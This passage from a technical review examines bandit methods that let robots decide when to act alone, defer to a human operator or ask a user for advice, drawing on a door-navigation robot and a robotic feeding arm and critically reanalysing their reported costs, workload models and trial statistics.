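The learned controller trains with deep deterministic policy gradients, a reinforcement learning method that uses two networks. The *actor* turns a state into a movement, and the *critic* estimates how much reward will follow a given movement in a given state. Training shifts the actor towards movements with higher estimated reward.

Practice alone works badly here. At the door, the robot is rewarded only for getting through, which an unskilled robot rarely does, so it has little to learn from. In the block-pushing simulation, a robot that only practised failed in about 82% of its 1,200 episodes.

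Whenever another controller completes an episode, the system stores the movements as a demonstration. After every time step, regardless of which controller is in charge, the system trains on 128 stored time steps from all episodes and 64 from demonstrations. For the demonstrations it adds *behaviour cloning*, a penalty on the distance between the actor's movement and the demonstrator's. It drops the penalty wherever the critic scores the actor's movement higher than the demonstrator's by more than a small tolerance, so the robot can eventually do better than the demonstrator. When Rigter and colleagues removed the tolerance, the system discarded most of the demonstrations and learned more slowly.

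The controller also adds random noise to its own movements to discover better ones. The noise shrinks by 0.2% with each solo episode, so about 60% of it remained after the 258 solo episodes of the real door trial. Some failures in that trial may therefore have come from this noise, in addition to those from experimenting with whether to defer.

### Why the predictor forgets

The 50-episode window on the learned controller's record keeps the estimates current and prevents old failures from making the robot defer indefinitely. With a permanent record, a robot that failed at a narrow door in its first week could keep deferring there even after a hundred demonstrations had taught it how to get through. Because the window counts every episode, including the operator's, the failure drops out of the record while the robot defers. The estimate then returns to its starting value and the robot tries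 again.

This design resembles the sliding-window UCB method that Garivier and Moulines (2008) introduced in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*. An ordinary UCB method tries an arm less and less often once it looks bad, which is efficient if the arm stays bad but makes the method slow to notice if it improves. They prove that any method with logarithmic regret when rewards are fixed can have regret of at least order T/log T over T decisions when rewards change, which is nearly as bad as making errors at a constant rate. With a well-chosen window, the sliding-window method's regret can grow at close to the square root of T, which is about the best any method can do. Their proofs cover sudden changes and ignore context, whereas a robot's skill usually grows gradually, so they help explain the design but don't guarantee its results.

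Forgetting raises the average cost when the robot doesn't improve. A robot that meets only one door, which it can never get through, fails once, defers for 49 episodes and tries again. Its average cost is 54/50 = 1.08 per episode, against 1 for always deferring. If it instead meets ten impossible doors in rotation, so different that the kernel shares no results between them, it sees each door every tenth episode and retries it on every fifth visit. The average cost then rises to 1.8. A window of 50 episodes therefore suits tasks whose starting states are similar enough to share results. Rigter and colleagues used 50 in all their experiments and don't report trying other lengths.

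Because the fixed controller's skill doesn't change, the system uses all of its past attempts rather than a window of recent ones. But the bonus in the optimistic cost rule, unlike the one in standard UCB, doesn't grow with time. So after an unlucky failure at an isolated starting state, the system may never try the fixed controller there again, even if that controller would nearly always succeed.

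### Block pushing and simulated navigation

Rigter and colleagues ran each method 15 times on each of two simulated tasks. In block pushing, a robot arm pushed a block of varying length and position across a table for 1,200 episodes, trying not to drop it. In simulated navigation, a wheeled robot drove through a gap of varying width for 400 episodes. They recorded a person doing each task from every starting state and replayed the recording whenever the robot deferred, so every method had the same operator. The operator never failed, partly because they left out gaps under 0.68 metres, the narrowest that a person could reliably drive the 0.62-metre robot through.

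The main baseline was "operator first, then learner", which collects a fixed number of demonstrations at the start and then always uses the learned controller. The table gives average total costs at c_d = 1 and c_f = 5. The last row comes from these cost settings, not from the experiments, since a perfect operator costs exactly 1 per episode.

| Method | Block pushing: cost | Operator episodes | Navigation: cost | Operator episodes |
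|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, α = 0.5 | 790 | 376 | 358 | 144 |
| Bandit, α = 1 | 820 | 332 | 366 | 110 |
| Bandit, α = 2 | 758 | 220 | 438 | 67 |
| Bandit with fixed controller, α = 1 | 746 | 197 | 433 | 57 |
| Operator first, fewest demonstrations tried | 1,029 | 200 | 517 | 70 |
| Operator first, most demonstrations tried | 934 | 400 | 349 | 130 |
| Fixed controller only | 1,613 | 0 | 443 | 0 |
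| Learned controller only | 4,947 | 0 | 1,811 | 0 |
| Always defer | 1,200 | 1,200 | 400 | 400 |

In block pushing, every version of the bandit beat every version of "operator first" and reduced total cost by about a third compared with always deferring. The exploration weight had a large effect on how often the robot used the operator, but no clear effect on total cost. The differences between the total costs of 758, 790 and 820 are small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 117 to 167).

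The bandits compared less favourably on the navigation task. "Operator first" with 130 demonstrations had the lowest cost, 349, though the difference from the best bandit is well within the noise. Rigter and colleagues suggest that collecting demonstrations early helped because the robot could learn this simpler task from them alone. The bandit with α = 2 explored so much that its cost was higher than that of always deferring.

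I think the fairest case for the bandit in navigation is that it doesn't need someone to guess the right number of demonstrations.

The same rule with 70 demonstrations had a cost of 517. However, in both tasks the cost of "operator first" was still falling at the largest number of demonstrations tried, so more might have lowered it further.

Adding the fixed controller helped in block pushing and hurt in navigation. In both tasks the robot used the operator less and relied on the fixed controller where it was likely to succeed. In block pushing, that controller had itself learned from human demonstrations and moved much as a person would. In navigation it was standard route-planning software that drove differently, and Rigter and colleagues think the learned controller had trouble learning from two dissimilar teachers. The bandit can't take this into account, because it values an episode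 only by its immediate cost and ignores what the episode teaches. (Planning which skills to teach is a separate problem.)

Rigter and colleagues also tried a method that ignores the starting state and picks controllers at random, favouring those with low recent costs. Its cost in block pushing was 1,178 to 1,266, about the same as always deferring. They conclude that using the context is the key to their results. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of context, because the method's choices stayed very random. At its slowest setting, even after 1,200 episodes, it picked a controller with a cost 0.5 lower per episode only about 1.8 times as often as the other controller.

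### Other prices and a limited budget

In block pushing, the bandit still had a lower total cost than "operator first" when the failure cost changed. At failure costs of 3, 5 and 7, the bandit's total costs were 629, 820 and 1,067, against 715, 959 and 1,154 for "operator first" with a similar number of demonstrations. As the failure cost rose from 3 to 7, the bandit deferred more often, and its average number of failures fell from about 116 to 92. Always deferring would have given a total cost of 1,200 at any of these failure costs, so the bandit's advantage over it shrank from 571 to 133.

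In another test, Rigter and colleagues allowed only 120 demonstrations, after which the learned controller had to handle every episode alone. After each regular episode, they measured the controller's skill in an extra episode without the operator. "Operator first" was ahead early on because it received all its demonstrations at the start, but the bandit reached a high success rate sooner. They attribute this to the bandit using its demonstrations at starting states the robot can't yet handle, where it has most to learn. Oxford Robotics Institute's *Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, a summary for general readers, makes the stronger claim that the bandit produces a better policy. The test had only five runs per method, so it is safer to claim only that the bandit learned faster.

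### The real door

On the real Turtlebot, each method had a single run of 400 episodes. The bandit used the operator 142 times and had a total cost of 442. "Operator first", with the same number of demonstrations, had a total cost of 517. At a cost of 1 per demonstration and 5 per failure, that works out to 60 failures for the bandit and 75 for "operator first", each out of 258 episodes without the operator.

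One run per method is too few to show that the bandit is better. In simulated navigation, which also had 400 episodes, the standard deviation of cost between runs was 48 for the bandit with α = 1 and 75 for "operator first" with 100 demonstrations. If costs on the real robot varied as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 89, larger than the observed gap of 75.

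Always deferring would have cost 400, less than either method. The bandit's solo episodes succeeded 77% of the time, below the break-even probability of 80%. The system could still be worthwhile over a longer period, because the robot's cost should fall as it learns while the operator's stays the same. If the trained robot went on to drive alone and fail one time in ten, it would cost 0.5 per episode and make up the difference of 42 in 84 episodes. The system's value therefore depends on how long the robot stays in service after it has learned, which can't be determined from a 400-episode trial.

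The total also excludes the 100 attempts used to choose the length scale, made by a controller that failed about half the time. If those attempts took place at the real door, with the same penalty for failures, they add about 250 to the total, more than three times the bandit's advantage over its rival. A designer could avoid much of this by estimating the length scale during operation, which Rigter and colleagues left for future work.

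They also left imperfect operators for future work, although the optimistic cost rule can handle them. The system would record how often the operator succeeds, as it does for the other controllers.

### How newer systems make the choice

The most similar recent method is the scheduler that Telrandhe and Sharma plan for their tabletop robot. It also treats a call for help as an arm with a penalty and estimates success from a sliding window of recent attempts. It keeps a separate estimate for each coarse region of the table, whereas Rigter and colleagues use a kernel to share results. It also penalizes robot time and joint movement, so even an unaided success carries some penalty. The person only resets the scene, so a call neither completes the task nor provides a demonstration. So far, the robot has run only with simpler rules, not the planned scheduler. When it also called a person after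 two failures in a row, it used twice as many interventions per success and showed no benefit.

*TEAR* (Zhang, Liu and Li, 2026) switches between a remote operator and a general-purpose robot policy during an episode. It assigns no penalties to its choices and does no exploration. It learns when to switch by imitating experts, using camera images and the quality of the network connection as inputs. Connection quality matters because even a perfect operator can't control the robot when commands don't arrive, and in the paper's tests the network periodically dropped every command.

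On a real arm that put toy ducks on a plate, their system succeeded in 9 of 10 trials, compared with all 10 for the operator alone and 5 for the robot alone. The operator drove for 27% of the time, but successful trials averaged 64 seconds, compared with 28 for the operator alone. The operator therefore drove for roughly 17 seconds per trial instead of 28, or about 40% less. The operator also has to stay available throughout, since control can come back at any moment. People made 4 of the 22 switches by hand, so the trials weren't fully automatic.

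Other systems replace the operator with a more capable AI model. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry to a simulated household robotics contest, in which either a learned policy or an AI agent called Astra controls the robot from the start of an episode. The team chose the controller for each task in advance, mostly from earlier tests, and gave Astra 14 tasks on which the learned policy was weak. Astra scored 0.639 on these tasks, against 0.108 for the learned policy, but a typical episode took about 38 minutes and cost tens of dollars. Choosing one controller per task needs no exploration, but it treats easy and hard episodes of a task the same way.

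In *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026), the robot's policy learns to call Astra partway through a task. The researchers went back to 13 saved states from just before Astra stepped in and let the robot continue alone, five times from each. A robot at a real door can't go back and retry like this. The robot succeeded in 33 of the 65 attempts, so it was calling for help in difficult situations, but about half the time it would have managed without help.

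Some designs leave the decision to people. In *HELP* (2026), a worker on the floor watches several robots and can press a key to make any of them hand over to a remote operator. This catches problems the robot doesn't recognise, but requires someone to keep watching. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) divides the steps of a task between a robot and a person, based partly on how likely the person is to agree to help.

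Handing over a whole episode, as the door robot does, may also be harder on operators than the time it takes would indicate. *SAPS* (2026) compared full teleoperation with three ways of sharing control between the operator and a robot policy. On real hardware, all three reduced the operators' workload, and none of the 13 participants ranked full teleoperation first.

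## Asking a user for advice while limiting their workload

Giving advice takes less effort than driving a robot, but people tire of answering questions. Banerjee and colleagues studied this trade-off with their feeding robot, an arm intended for people who can't eat without help, of whom there are about a million in the United States. Grocery stores sell tens of thousands of foods, so the arm will keep encountering foods it has never picked up. The person it is feeding can tell it how to pick them up, but may be busy talking or watching television.

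### Six ways to pick up a bite

The robot's arm holds a motorised fork that it can set to three tilts and two rotations, either lined up with the food or turned 90 degrees, which gives it six actions. A banana slice is soft and needs an angled fork, while a carrot needs a firm push with the tines across its long side. All six actions work on cantaloupe.

If the robot asks the user instead, it keeps using the action they name on that piece of food until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. Banerjee and colleagues assume that the user always names the action most likely to succeed, so in their model advice can never make the robot do worse. The only drawback of asking is the user's workload, so the robot has to predict it. Other researchers estimate workload from brain activity or pupil size, but the user would have to wear sensors at every meal.

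### The workload study

Banerjee and colleagues collected workload ratings from 89 people without mobility limitations, 14 with them, and three occupational therapists who simulated such limitations. In an online study lasting about 90 minutes, a simulated robot interrupted the participants with questions while the researchers varied four factors.

| What varied | Settings |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of the question | Easy or hard |
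| Type of answer | Multiple choice, drawing a box around a food, or an open-ended explanation |
| Time between questions | One or two minutes |
| Distraction | None, adding numbers, or transcribing a video |

Each participant spent five and a half minutes on each of the 12 combinations of difficulty, timing and distraction. In one multiple-choice question, participants had to pick which of two images showed tofu. In a hard open-ended question, they had to describe how they would skewer an item with a fork.

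After every question, participants filled in a shortened version of the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire originally developed for pilots. It asks people to rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their own performance and effort, and their frustration. Banerjee and colleagues left out physical demand and used five-point scales, then combined three of the ratings into one score between 0 and 1:

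workload = 0.4 × mental demand + 0.2 × time pressure + 0.4 × effort.

For example, ratings of 3, 2 and 3 out of 5 become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 when rescaled, and give a workload of 0.45.

The average was 0.36 for people without mobility limitations and 0.40 for the group that included the therapists. The difference was highly significant in a statistical test, but the test compared individual ratings (4,272 in the first group and 705 in the second), which are not independent because each person gave dozens of them. With only 17 people in the second group, the evidence for a real difference is weaker than the test result suggests.

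Banerjee and colleagues varied how often the questions came, but didn't compare questions asked during breaks with those asked at busy moments. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which a computer interrupted people either in the middle of a task or at a natural break. Interruptions in the middle caused more errors and anxiety and made the task take longer. A feeding robot could probably reduce the burden by waiting until the user has finished a sentence.

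### Predicting the workload of the next question

The workload model is a linear regression. It divides time into steps of 10 seconds and predicts

workload now = γ × starting workload + Σ vᵢᵀqₜ₋ᵢ + k, summed over i = 0 to H − 1.

Here qₜ₋ᵢ describes the question asked i steps ago. It is a list of zeros and ones that records the difficulty, the type of answer and the distraction, and it is all zeros if the robot asked nothing. The regression fits γ, the constant k and the weights vᵢ, which determine how much each question adds. H is the number of past steps the model includes.

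Suppose, using made-up numbers, that γ is 0.5, the starting workload is 0.5, k is 0.05, and a question asked now adds 0.1. The predicted workload is 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.4. If the robot also asked something 20 seconds ago, and that question still adds 0.06, the prediction rises to 0.46.

For people without mobility limitations, the version chosen for real use had H = 5, so it used the previous 50 seconds of history. Its mean squared error on held-out ratings was 0.057, or a typical error of about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is better than the typical error of about 0.31 from always predicting the average starting workload, but the model's predictions for a single question are still rough.

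Earlier questions contributed almost nothing to this accuracy. A version with H = 1, which considers only the current question, had the same error. This is probably because questions came at least a minute apart, so a 50-second window would normally contain only the question that the participant was rating. The data could show how hard questions compare with easy ones, but not what happens when a robot asks three questions in 30 seconds.

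In the real-world trial, Banerjee and colleagues fixed the starting workload at 0.5 and treried every request as an easy multiple-choice question with no distraction. They chose H = 1 for the model fitted to both groups together. With those settings, every term in the formula is constant, so the predicted workload of a question is the same at the first bite and the twentieth. In the 50-second version, the prediction can vary only if the robot has asked something within the last 50 seconds. In practice, the learned model therefore assigns nearly the same workload to every question.

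### How LinUCB-QG decides

LinUCB-QG (the letters stand for "query gap") adds a test for asking to ordinary LinUCB. For each piece of food it does the following.

1. For each of the six actions, it computes LinUCB's estimated chance of success and its uncertainty. The estimate plus α times the uncertainty is the action's upper bound, and the estimate minus the same amount is its lower bound.
2. It finds the action with the highest upper bound, the leader, and the one with the next highest, the runner-up.
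3. It computes the gap G = (runner-up's upper bound) − (leader's lower bound).
4. It predicts the user's workload if it asks now.
5. It asks if G is greater than s times the predicted workload, where s is a scaling factor set by the designer. Otherwise it uses the leader.
6. It observes whether the action it carried out succeeded, and learns from the result.

Suppose the leader has an estimate of 0.7 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and the runner-up has an estimate of 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.2. The predicted workload is 0.4 and s is 0.2, so the gap has to exceed 0.08.

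| | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's range | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| Runner-up's range | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Gap G | 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.65 = −0.05 |
| Choice | Ask | Use the leader |

With α = 1, the ranges overlap, so the runner-up might be the better action, and the robot asks. With α = 0.5, the leading action's lower bound is above the runner-up's upper bound, so the robot acts. Workload can also change the decision. If recent questions had raised the predicted workload from 0.4 to 0.55, the threshold would be 0.11 and the robot would act even with α = 1.

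If all the ranges are correct, no action can beat the leader by more than the gap G, because the other four actions have lower upper bounds than the runner-up. By acting alone, the robot lowers its chance of success by at most s times the predicted workload, which is 0.08 here.

The likely benefit of asking is much smaller than this maximum. If each true success rate in the α = 1 column were equally likely to be anywhere in its range, the runner-up would be better only about 6% of the time. Switching to it in just those cases would raise the average chance of success by about 0.002. If the designer gives success a weight of 0.7 and workload a weight of 0.3, a question with a workload of 0.4 is worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by at least about 0.17. An answer can also help with later bites of the same food, but asking over such a small gap would rarely be worth the workload.

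The scaling factor therefore can't be read off from the weights on success and workload. Banerjee and colleagues tuned it, choosing the value that gave the best combined score on foods set aside for the purpose. In one sample run s was 4. At a predicted workload of 0.5, the gap then has to exceed 2 before the robot asks. Two success rates can't differ by more than 1, so at that setting the limit on losses no longer means anything. (The gap itself can be that large, since LinUCB's bounds aren't true probabilities.)

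### Results in simulation

The simulation used recordings of 16 foods, with 30 attempts for each of the six actions. Banerjee and colleagues used twelve foods for pretraining and two, cantaloupe and grape, for tuning, so the test results come from only two foods, banana and carrot. Each run had five pieces of food, with up to ten attempts at each. They repeated the runs with three random seeds, so each average for LinUCB-QG is based on 15 pieces of food.

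They compared it with three other methods. Plain LinUCB never asks the user for advice, while "Always ask" does so for every piece of food. LinUCB-ExpDecay asks at random when it first sees a piece, with a probability that shrinks as it sees more food and doesn't depend on workload. The combined score is w times the average chance of success per attempt, minus (1 − w) times the change in workload over the run. The table shows scores for w = 0.7, with the workload predicted by models fitted to different groups.

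| Workload model fitted to | LinUCB | Always ask | LinUCB-ExpDecay | LinUCB-QG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without mobility limitations | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| People with mobility limitations, and therapists | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Both groups | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

LinUCB-QG tied with always asking in the first row and came first by 0.02 in the third, where the standard deviations of the two best scores were about 0.13. It had the lowest score in the second row, which matters most for the people who would use the robot. In that row, either never asking or always asking scored highest at every weight w from 0.2 to 0.9. Banerjee and colleagues describe LinUCB-QG as better than or competitive with the other methods within the uncertainty of the simulation. That description is fair, but 15 pieces of food are too few to establish that LinUCB-QG is better.

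LinUCB-QG asked less often when questions were more burdensome. It asked about 87% of the food under the first model, 67% under the combined model and 33% under the second, where questions were most burdensome. As it asked less, its average chance of success per attempt fell from 0.67 to 0.50 to 0.34, but stayed above plain LinUCB's 0.29.

The workload models look unreliable in this setting. Every run began at a workload of 0.5. Always asking lowered it to about 0.23 under the first model and raised it to the maximum of 1 under the second. The two groups' average ratings had differed by only 0.04, so most of this contrast probably comes from how the models extrapolate to a series of questions. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions over time aren't always intuitive, because they had no ratings from the periods between questions.

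In another experiment, they had LinUCB-QG decide using one workload model and scored it using the model for people with mobility limitations. With w = 0.4, it scored 0.27 when it used the model for people without limitations and 0.37 when it used the combined model. They conclude that including data from the intended users is crucial. The direction of the result is plausible, since a robot that underestimates the burden will ask too often. However, plain LinUCB scored 0.42 on the same measure without asking anything.

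### The trial with real users

Banerjee and colleagues then tested three of the methods on a real arm with 19 people. Eighteen were between 19 and 31 and had no mobility limitations. The other was a 46-year-old who had had multiple sclerosis since age 19. Each person used all three methods, in an order that varied between participants. With each method, they received two plates holding a piece of banana, carrot and cantaloupe. The robot had up to three attempts at each piece. Participants answered its questions by voice and had no other task to distract them.

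| Method | Pieces picked up per plate | Success per attempt | Questions per plate | Change in workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 2.00 | 0.38 | 0 | −0.02 |
| LinUCB-QG | 2.53 | 0.68 | 1.74 | 0.21 |
| Always ask | 2.68 | 0.87 | 3 | 0.39 |

LinUCB-QG picked up 26% more food than the autonomous method and increased workload 47% less than always asking did. Both differences were statistically significant. LinUCB usually picked up the carrot and the cantaloupe within two attempts but struggled with the banana, so the banana accounts for most of the improvement. LinUCB-QG also asked about at least 37% of the carrots and cantaloupes, since it asked 1.74 questions per plate and asks at most once about each piece.

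LinUCB-QG's questions were more productive than the extra ones added by always asking. Compared with LinUCB, LinUCB-QG asked 1.74 more questions and gained 0.53 more pieces per plate, or 0.30 per question. Always asking added another 1.26 questions and gained another 0.15 pieces, or 0.12 per question. Workload rose by about the same amount per question in both steps, 0.13 and 0.14.

A robot that asks at random would be a harder baseline to beat. If it asked for help with 58% of the pieces, it would ask the same 1.74 questions per plate and would pick up about 2.4 pieces on average, estimated from the results for always asking and never asking. LinUCB-QG would pick up about 0.14 more pieces per plate. The trial didn't test a robot that asks at random, or a version of LinUCB-QG with a fixed penalty per question. Its results therefore support asking selectively, but can't show how much the workload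 model contributed.

The best method also depends on how a user weighs getting food against the workload of being asked. When the simulation's combined score is applied to the trial averages, LinUCB-QG scores best only for w between about 0.43 and 0.49. Never asking is better below that range, and always asking is better above it, by a clear margin at w = 0.7, the weight in the simulation table. This calculation uses success per attempt, so it penalises every failed attempt to pick up food. For a user who cares only whether the food eventually arrives, the relevant measure is the share of pieces picked up, and LinUCB-QG then scores best for w between about 0.57 and 0.78. The case for LinUCB-QG is therefore strongest for users who don't mind a few failed attempts.

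The participant with multiple sclerosis also rated LinUCB-QG as more successful than plain LinUCB. This person gave low ratings for mental and physical burden, time pressure and effort with all three methods, including the one that always asked. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that answering was simple, and that someone who often asks for help in daily life may find the robot's questions less of a burden. Always asking might have been the best choice for such a user. But this was only one person, and in the online study the group with mobility limitations reported slightly higher workload. The participant also said that wearing sensors to measure workload would add stress, which supports predicting it instead.

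Some users may even value being asked. Fang, Yang and colleagues argue in *Beyond Failure Recovery* that many people want to stay involved in a robot's decisions even when it is neither failing nor unsure. LinUCB-QG can't represent this preference because it treats every question as a burden.

### How far to trust the workload scores

The NASA-TLX questionnaire is the usual way to measure mental workload. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) list several of its weaknesses and mention that its popularity may owe more to NASA's name than to its accuracy. They also compared it with a more modern questionnaire and found little evidence that the two measured the same thing, or that either was sensitive enough for questions that matter to designers.

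One weakness of the 47% figure is that ratings don't rise in a straight line with workload, so the step from 3 to 4 may represent a different amount of extra work from the step from 4 to 5. The trial can show that people felt less burdened when the robot asked less, but not that the burden was 47% smaller in any physical sense. Banerjee and colleagues focus on changes in workload to reduce the effect of noisy ratings. This helps with people who rate everything high, but it doesn't make the steps equal.

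Combining the ratings into one score causes another problem. Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023), in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, found that the standard ways of doing this aren't mathematically meaningful, and recommended analysing each rating separately. The trial's main result holds when the ratings are analysed separately. Mental burden averaged 2.26 out of 5 with LinUCB-QG and 3.03 with always asking, time pressure averaged 2.08 and 2.58, and effort averaged 2.24 and 3.03. All three differences were significant. The algorithm still needs a combined score, however, because it has to compare workload with success.

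The trial's change scores are also flawed. Before each method, participants rated how burdened and how hurried they felt, but not their effort. The published averages match a calculation that sets starting effort at the bottom of the scale. If they were calculated this way, the whole effort rating counts as a change and makes up more than half of the total for both methods that ask. Without the effort rating, the changes would be about 0.08 for LinUCB-QG and 0.19 for always asking, so the conclusion still holds.

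Failures may also affect the ratings. Babaei and colleagues point out that poor performance can increase perceived workload, as well as result from it. A robot that drops three pieces of banana in a row may be tiring to watch even if it asks nothing. The trial's questions about burden and hurry specified "because of the robot querying you", which steers participants away from reporting this strain, so the scores may understate the burden of the autonomous method.

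Finally, the robot's workload prediction was based on different questions from the one it asked. The online study covered naming foods, drawing boxes and explaining failures, while the trial asked users to choose a way of skewering. Treating this as an easy multiple-choice question is reasonable for someone who knows the six options, but the closest example in the study, how to skewer an item with a fork, was a hard open-ended question. Designers who use this approach should collect ratings for the exact question the robot will ask, at the pace of a real meal.

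### Why uncertainty makes one robot ask and the other try

Both the feeding robot and Rigter and colleagues' door robot multiply their uncertainty by an exploration weight α, but a larger α has opposite effects on them. The door robot adds the weighted uncertainty to its own chance of success, so a larger α makes it act alone more often. The feeding robot uses LinUCB-QG, where a larger α widens the ranges and the gap, so it asks more often.

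The table shows this for a door robot with an estimated chance of success of 0.6, an uncertainty of 0.15 and a break-even probability of 0.8. The feeding robot has the same estimates as in the earlier example.

| α | Door robot: estimate plus bonus | Door robot's choice | Feeding robot: gap (threshold 0.08) | Feeding robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.675 | Defer | −0.05 | Act |
| 1 | 0.75 | Defer | 0.10 | Ask |
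| 1.5 | 0.825 | Act | 0.25 | Ask |

A designer who wants fewer failures should therefore lower α on the door robot, but may need to raise it on the feeding robot. Adjusting the scaling factor s is cleaner on the feeding robot because s changes only how readily the robot asks, whereas α also affects which action it tries when it acts alone.

The main reason for the difference is what each robot learns from the person. Deferring gives the door robot no evidence about its own success rate, so if it deferred whenever it was uncertain, it could never become more certain. A cautious rule that subtracted its starting uncertainty of 0.35 from its starting estimate of 0.8 would give 0.45, and the robot would defer. The same would happen in every later episode, even if the demonstrations had taught the controller to pass every door.

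The feeding robot carries out the user's advice itself, so asking can reduce its uncertainty without the risk of trying an action blindly. But this isn't guaranteed if the robot learns only from whether the named action succeeds. Suppose it has hardly tried action A, whose success rate it estimates at 0.5 with a range from 0.2 to 0.8, and knows from experience that action B succeeds 70% of the time. A is the leader because its upper bound is higher, but the gap between B's success rate and A's lower bound is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, so the robot asks. The user names B. The robot learns a little more about B and nothing about A, so it asks again at the next bite.

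Su, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *MixUCB*, deal with this by also learning from the user's choice. If the user names B, that is evidence that B is better than A. Their algorithm asks when the leader's own range is wider than a fixed threshold. They prove that, if the reward is linear in the context and the ranges are correct, the robot never acts alone when doing so would lose more than the threshold. The number of questions grows roughly with the logarithm of the deployment's length, but halving the threshold quadruples the upper bound they prove on that number. They note that a robot that didn't learn from the advice might keep asking indefinitely.

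Su and colleagues also tested the method on recordings from the same food data. It asked the user most often at the beginning and gradually stopped. They reduced each image to five numbers, and choosing actions by even the best linear prediction of success from those numbers worked poorly. The guarantee assumes that a linear prediction works, so it can't be relied on here, but the versions that learned from the actions the user named still did better than plain LinUCB.

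The harm from a failed experiment also matters. The door robot's early failures can be worthwhile if it then drives alone for months. When a robot feeds someone, a failed attempt can ruin a fragile piece of food and affects the person waiting for it. Gordon warns in *Tractably Adaptable Food Manipulation for Robot-Assisted Feeding* that too much exploration makes users uncomfortable by exposing them to failures and unpredictable movements. The user is already present and can answer in a few words, so it makes sense for the robot to ask first.

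The choice between the two rules depends on the type of help as well as the task. If the door robot's operator watched through its camera and told it which way to approach the door, the robot would drive itself and learn from the result. Asking when uncertain could then work for this robot too, provided the advice took less of the operator's time than driving.

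## Exploration when the robot learns only from what it tries

The door robot learns nothing about its own driving when it defers, so a few early failures can make it defer from then on, even at doors it could pass. An exploration bonus can get it to try driving again.

### One failure, followed for eight episodes

Suppose two robots work at identical doors, and each would get through nine times in ten on its own. Both assign a fixed value of 0.8 to deferring to the operator, and both fail their first solo attempt. The greedy robot values acting alone at the average result of its solo attempts. The other adds a bonus of 0.6√(ln t/n) to that average, where t is the current episode number and n is the number of solo attempts so far.

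| Episode | Greedy robot: estimate | Greedy robot's choice | Other robot: estimate plus bonus | Other robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | Defer | 0 + 0.50 = 0.50 | Defer |
| 3 | 0 | Defer | 0 + 0.63 = 0.63 | Defer |
| 4 | 0 | Defer | 0 + 0.71 = 0.71 | Defer |
| 5 | 0 | Defer | 0 + 0.76 = 0.76 | Defer |
| 6 | 0 | Defer | 0 + 0.803 = 0.803 | Act alone, passes |
| 7 | 0 | Defer | 0.50 + 0.59 = 1.09 | Act alone, passes |
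| 8 | 0 | Defer | 0.67 + 0.50 = 1.17 | Act alone, passes |

At episode 400 the greedy robot is still deferring, and it has lost about 40 units of reward compared with acting alone. The other robot has deferred four times and lost 0.4. The bonus also loses little reward at a door the robot can never pass. The robot would try in episodes 1, 6, 36 and 208, and then not again until episode 1,226. Those four failures in the first 400 episodes would lose 3.2 units compared with always deferring.

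The robot eventually tries again only because the bonus grows while it defers. A bonus of 0.6/√n would stay at 0.6 after the first failure, below the operator's 0.8, and the robot would never try again. LinUCB with a constant α has the same weakness. In the earlier worked example with the operator's value fixed at 0.8, a second failure at a half-closed door lowered the total for acting alone to 0.75. If every later door is half-closed, the total stays at 0.75 and the robot always defers. But if the robot gets through one more fully open door, the linear model raises the total at half-closed doors to 0.81, and the robot tries them again. Varied contexts can therefore partly replace a growing bonus.

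To prove that a greedy rule can get stuck, Slivkins and colleagues show that two events can happen together. The first is that the initial samples make the other arms look as they would in the decoy world. The second is that the average reward from the arm the rule keeps choosing stays close to its true value from then on. The second event is guaranteed for the door robot because its designer has fixed the operator's value.

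*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) adds that the resulting regret has a large variance. One robot may drive through nearly every door while an identical robot calls for help at all of them, so a fleet's average performance can hide the problem.

### When only a question teaches

Some systems have the opposite problem and learn only when they defer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that either answers a question itself or passes it to a human expert. The expert's answer reveals whether the model was right, but if the model's answer goes out without a review, the system learns nothing. A robot that sorts parts into bins that nobody inspects would have the same problem.

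A lucky first result can make a greedy rule stop asking for reviews too early. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a review has a loss of 0.25, so a review is better when the model's accuracy is below 75%. At some level of confidence, the model is right 60% of the time, but the first review happens to find a correct answer. The greedy rule then estimates the accuracy at 100% and stops asking for reviews at that level. Each later answer loses an average of 0.15 more than a review would, and without new reviews the estimate is never corrected.

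To avoid relying on the model too soon, Saketos and colleagues assume its accuracy is the lowest that is still plausible given the reviews so far, so the system keeps asking the expert until the evidence is strong. In a run of 100,000 questions with no waiting time for the expert, their formula would require 49 correct reviews in a row before the system relied on the model at a given confidence level. They prove that regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions when each level's accuracy is clearly above or below the point where reviews become worthwhile, and roughly with the square root in the worst case. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can improve on these rates in general.

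In the experiments, a version with a less cautious bound had the lowest regret in all six combinations of model and data set, sometimes a quarter of the standard version's. Some pessimism is necessary, but the proofs seem to use more than the system needs.

A designer should therefore check which choice produces evidence before copying an exploration rule. An optimistic bonus for acting alone helps the door robot but would make the unchecked sorting robot worse. The feeding robot is an intermediate case, because it sees the result of an action whether or not the user named that action.

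### Why ordinary bandit algorithms may fail

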